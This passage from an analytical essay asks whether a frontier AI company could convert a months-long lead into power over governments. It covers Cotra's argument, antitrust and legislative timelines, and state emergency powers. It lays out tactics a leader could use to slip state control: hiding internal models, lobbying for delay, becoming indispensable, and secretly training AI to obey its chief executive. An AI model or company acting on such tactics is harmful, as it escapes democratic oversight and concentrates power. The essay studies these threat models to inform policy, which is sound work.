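All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but a lead is the time the follower still needs to match the leader's best system. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), written in July, estimates both. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the first measure. But if past trends continued, the two fastest-improving Chinese developers would need almost nine months from April to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched that month.

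Counting from the April launch also understates how far the followers lagged, because Anthropic's staff had been able to use a version of Mythos Preview since February 24, six weeks earlier.

The delay between internal use and release could grow. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources in November. According to a summary by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or even whether to train new ones. If a leader stopped releasing its best models, rivals would appear to catch up even while its real lead grew. UberTool, which keeps its tools private for profit rather than safety, would look the same from outside.

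### How a few months could become a large lead

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies the future of AI, argues that a lead of today's size could be enough to give one company power over governments. The argument in Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, published in June, has five steps:

1. People will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Developers already use it to find software flaws before attackers do, and auditors and police may soon need it too.
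2. The top companies are within a few months of each other, so several of them could provide this protection.
3. Once AI does much of the work of AI research, a few months will contain far more progress.
4. The leader's system may then become so much better than the rest that neither people nor other companies' systems can defend against it.
5. Governments would have to rely on the leader's own AI for protection from that AI.

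Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI makes its research ten times faster. Its rival reaches the same point six months later and speeds up just as much. The leader is still six months ahead on the calendar, but the rival now faces a system that would have taken five more years to develop at the old speed.

The company could sell this system to the police and the army, perhaps after secretly training it to obey the chief executive. Or it could keep the system to itself and use it to design weapons. Cotra thinks either could threaten the state. Both depend on very fast progress and on the company controlling its AI well enough to make it follow the plan.

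Keeping several companies level would help, but Cotra thinks that would be hard to arrange and would leave each company less time for safety work. Cotra prefers two other rules. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally and train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Someone outside the company would have to check that it follows both rules.

### Why leads have stayed small

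AI companies copy each other quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months, despite having far less information than its developers. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Researchers talk to each other and change jobs, and a successful product shows everyone that an approach works. The companies also buy from the same few chipmakers, so a leader can't easily keep better hardware to itself.

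SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argues that the gap widens with each new advance and narrows as rivals work out how it was made. DeepSeek's V3, for example, came out seven months after OpenAI's GPT-4o and roughly matched it.

But copying is unlikely to make up for a large shortage of chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could offset much, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage. The other kinds of copying help less, because the leader can also copy its followers and hire their staff.

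UberTool would block most of these routes. It releases nothing for rivals to study, and the AI systems that do its research don't pass information to outsiders or move to other companies. It could also run more of these systems than a rival with fewer chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought AI's help with research was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

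### Could one company outgrow everyone else?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world completely. According to Katja Grace's summary of his answer in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a project is more likely to gain one if progress is fast, ideas spread slowly and no government regulates it or takes its gains. Leading projects in history were usually a few months to a few years ahead. If progress is accelerating, a close second can still be far behind when the first project finishes.

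Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the same post that new technologies rarely give a small group this much power, because the group earns more by selling the technology widely and the rest of the world can do more research than the group can. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else.

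That multiple depends on the starting size. A billion dollars times 10,000 is $10 trillion, and a company that already spends $100 billion a year could reach the same figure with a hundredfold increase. That is still an enormous jump, but the required multiple is much smaller than it was because AI companies have grown so large.

Companies usually stop growing partly because large organizations are hard to run. A hundred employees form 4,950 pairs of people who might need to coordinate, and a thousand form 499,500. Employees also have their own goals, so they may hide mistakes or exaggerate their budget needs. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that copies of one AI would have the same goals and could tell each other the truth. A company they ran could therefore grow much larger.

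It could also gain by merging monopolies. Suppose one company makes a chip for $100 and sells it for $300. Its customer turns down a project that needs the chip and would earn only $200. If the two companies merge, the chip costs them $100, so they go ahead. Dai thinks countries that limit company size would fall behind those that don't, and would have less reason to keep the limits.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that AI would make companies more efficient but doubted that they would become so powerful. He argued that laws already stop companies from merging into giants, and that voters who fear concentrated power would want to keep those laws. He added that an inefficient country doesn't disappear as a bankrupt company does. He worried more about governments that use AI to escape the control of their voters. Dai noted that American merger law forbids deals that reduce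 competition, so it may not stop two monopolies in different industries from merging. UberTool wouldn't need mergers anyway, because it could enter each industry itself.

### Six months against the courts and Congress

Past antitrust cases give a rough idea of how long a company's lead could grow before the law constrained it. The US government's case against AT&T, filed in January 1949, ended in a consent decree 84 months later, in January 1956. The US case against Microsoft took 54 months to reach the 2002 judgment, and the Google search case took 62 months to reach its final judgment, which is still under appeal.

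Congress can be much faster. The bill to force the sale of TikTok was introduced in the House on March 5, 2024, and President Biden signed a version of it on April 24, 50 days later. TikTok's owner then had until January 19, 2025 to comply, about ten and a half months after the bill was introduced.

Suppose an AI company starts six months ahead, and its rivals continue at today's speed while its own research runs *s* times faster. After *T* months, its lead is

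6 + (*s* − 1)*T*

months of research at today's speed.

| Process | Time taken, in months | Final lead at normal speed | Final lead at 3 times normal speed | Final lead at 10 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok law, bill to signature | 1.6 | 6 | 9 | 20 |
| TikTok law, bill to deadline | 10.5 | 6 | 27 | 101 |
| Microsoft, complaint to judgment | 54 | 6 | 114 | 492 |
| Google, complaint to judgment | 62 | 6 | 130 | 564 |
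| AT&T, 1949 complaint to 1956 decree | 84 | 6 | 174 | 762 |

At normal speed, the lead doesn't grow, but the antitrust cases are still too slow to help much. Rivals would match the leader's original model after six months, so an order to share that model years later would give them nothing. The largest figures in the last column are implausible, since 762 months is more than 63 years. A company running at ten times normal speed would hit some other limit long before a court finished.

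Suppose the company is beyond reach once it is three years ahead. At three times normal speed, the state has 15 months to act, so a law like TikTok's would take effect in time. At ten times, the state has about 100 days. Congress could pass the law by then, but the company would not have to comply until seven months after it was beyond reach. If two years ahead is already beyond reach, the state has nine months at the slower speed and two at the faster, and the law would take effect too late in either case.

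Even a law that passes quickly may be slow to produce results. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement of the TikTok law, and TikTok's American business changed hands only in January 2026, more than 22 months after the bill was introduced.

The example makes several assumptions that may fail:

- **Rivals stay at normal speed.** If they get the same speedup six months after the leader, the lead stops growing at 18 months of research at three times normal speed, or 60 months at ten times.
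- **All research speeds up equally.** If half of today's research time goes to experiments that AI can't shorten, then even instant thinking would only double the overall speed.
- **Nobody can act before the final order.** Italy's competition authority suspended Meta's WhatsApp rules while it was still investigating them, and a court can sometimes do the same.
- **The state starts as soon as the speedup does.** If officials notice six months late, they have nine months left at three times normal speed. At ten times, they have already missed the three-year limit.

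### Would officials notice?

In 2021 several companies said publicly that they were trying to build general AI, and governments hardly reacted. If a company had announced a private nuclear arsenal, the police would have acted immediately. But officials could dismiss the AI companies' claims as marketing, and most people outside the field thought general AI was remote or would arrive gradually. Governments also neglect dangers they understand much better, such as pandemics.

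Governments that ignored general AI in 2021 began paying attention after ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and officials could try a capable model themselves. AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. In April 2026 it saw some of the largest jumps since its tests began, in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and these prompted international warnings. By the end of the year, American officials were restricting models, negotiating over cryptography and drafting emergency powers. Governments' earlier neglect is therefore weak evidence that they would ignore a runaway leader now.

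Officials can easily find the companies training frontier models, because the training needs huge data centers. Grace summarizes Bostrom's view that large projects are easy to monitor, while small ones designed to be secret are hard to trace. But officials have to test a model, or hear from someone who has used it, to learn how capable it is.

American intelligence officials examine unreleased models, according to VandeHei, but no federal law gives them a general right to do so. The FRONTIER Act would require reports on internal use, though not from a company without revenue. UberTool might therefore be able to disclose very little without breaking the law.

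Staff are the other main source of information about a company's progress. Mills found more than two dozen people willing to discuss unreleased models, so today's large companies struggle to keep their progress secret. A company that replaced most of its researchers with AI would have fewer people who could warn outsiders.

A rule could also make the company reveal its best model before using it to get further ahead. Amodei's November proposal included a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company could use a new model to help build a better one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed also requiring public access to the model for at least 90 days of that period. Officials would then see what the leader had, and rivals could use the model and learn from its answers.

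Patel's rule would be hard to reconcile with the fears Mills reported. If a model were too dangerous to release, the company couldn't use it to build a successor either, so the rule would in effect pause AI-assisted research. This may please people who fear the technology, but it would also tempt the company to release a model too soon. An inspector would still have to check that staff weren't using the model secretly.

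### How the leader could gain time

The leader doesn't have to defeat the state. At ten times normal speed, a delay of three months could be enough.

Secrecy is the company's easiest defense. It could release a model only slightly better than its rivals' and keep the much better one for its own researchers, so public rankings would show a close race. It could also hide its speedup by spreading new products over several years.

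The company could delay a response without having to persuade anyone that its lead is harmless. It could lobby for a study before any law, for a long compliance period, or for a regulator that needs a year to hire staff. If it lost in court, it could appeal. Google was still contesting the remedies against it more than six years after the government sued.

Making itself indispensable would probably be the company's best defence against government action. If hospitals, banks and the army all use its AI, switching it off would harm the public immediately. Officials who wanted to break up the company might need its AI to defend their own networks while they did so. Cotra fears this situation, which the company could reach just by selling a good product at a low price.

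The company could also threaten to move abroad. Its staff could leave quickly and it could copy its weights in hours. But it can't move a data center, and few countries have enough spare chips and electricity for a frontier developer. Its home government could also block the export of chips or technology. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta, but in January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would investigate whether the deal broke Chinese export rules. Moving would also subject the company to another government, which might want the technology just as much.

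### What a state can do in days

Courts and ordinary legislation are a government's slowest tools. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats it as plausible that the first general AI project could become a world government. But it considers a private company the least likely project to do so, because the company's own government can monitor it, has far more force, and can take control once the danger is clear.

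A large data center has a known address, so police can enter it. The power company can cut its supply, although backup generators may keep it running for a while. Governments can also stop deliveries of new chips, which come from very few suppliers. This would slow the company's growth but not stop its research, because it would keep the chips it had.

Governments have acted this fast before. President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States on March 6, 1933, two days after taking office. On March 9 Congress received a bill, passed it and sent it to him to sign. Sound banks began to reopen the following week with the Treasury's permission. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market without a new law.

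Christiano, who thinks AI is unlikely to let a small group take over, wrote in a comment on Grace's post that governments or others would more likely confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than let it start stealing the world's resources. A reader named Linch told Cotra to expect the government to nationalize the leading companies, at least in part. Forethought also expects a government to step in, and warns that it would then have to organize its own project in haste.

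President Roosevelt's closure of the banks in 1933 is a strong reply to the claim that a leading AI company would move too fast for the state to stop it, but such a response requires officials to be both certain and willing. In 1933 everyone could see that the banks were failing. A company with a secret AI lead might look like any other successful company until very late, and a president who closed it by mistake would damage the economy, help foreign rivals and probably lose in court. Officials would also hesitate if their own defenses ran on the company's AI.

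Force also suits some responses better than others. Soldiers can shut down or guard a data center within a day, which is enough for a temporary halt or a takeover. They can't write a lasting definition of superintelligence or enable a rival to use the leader's methods. A government that acted in days would still need months to decide what should happen to the technology afterward.
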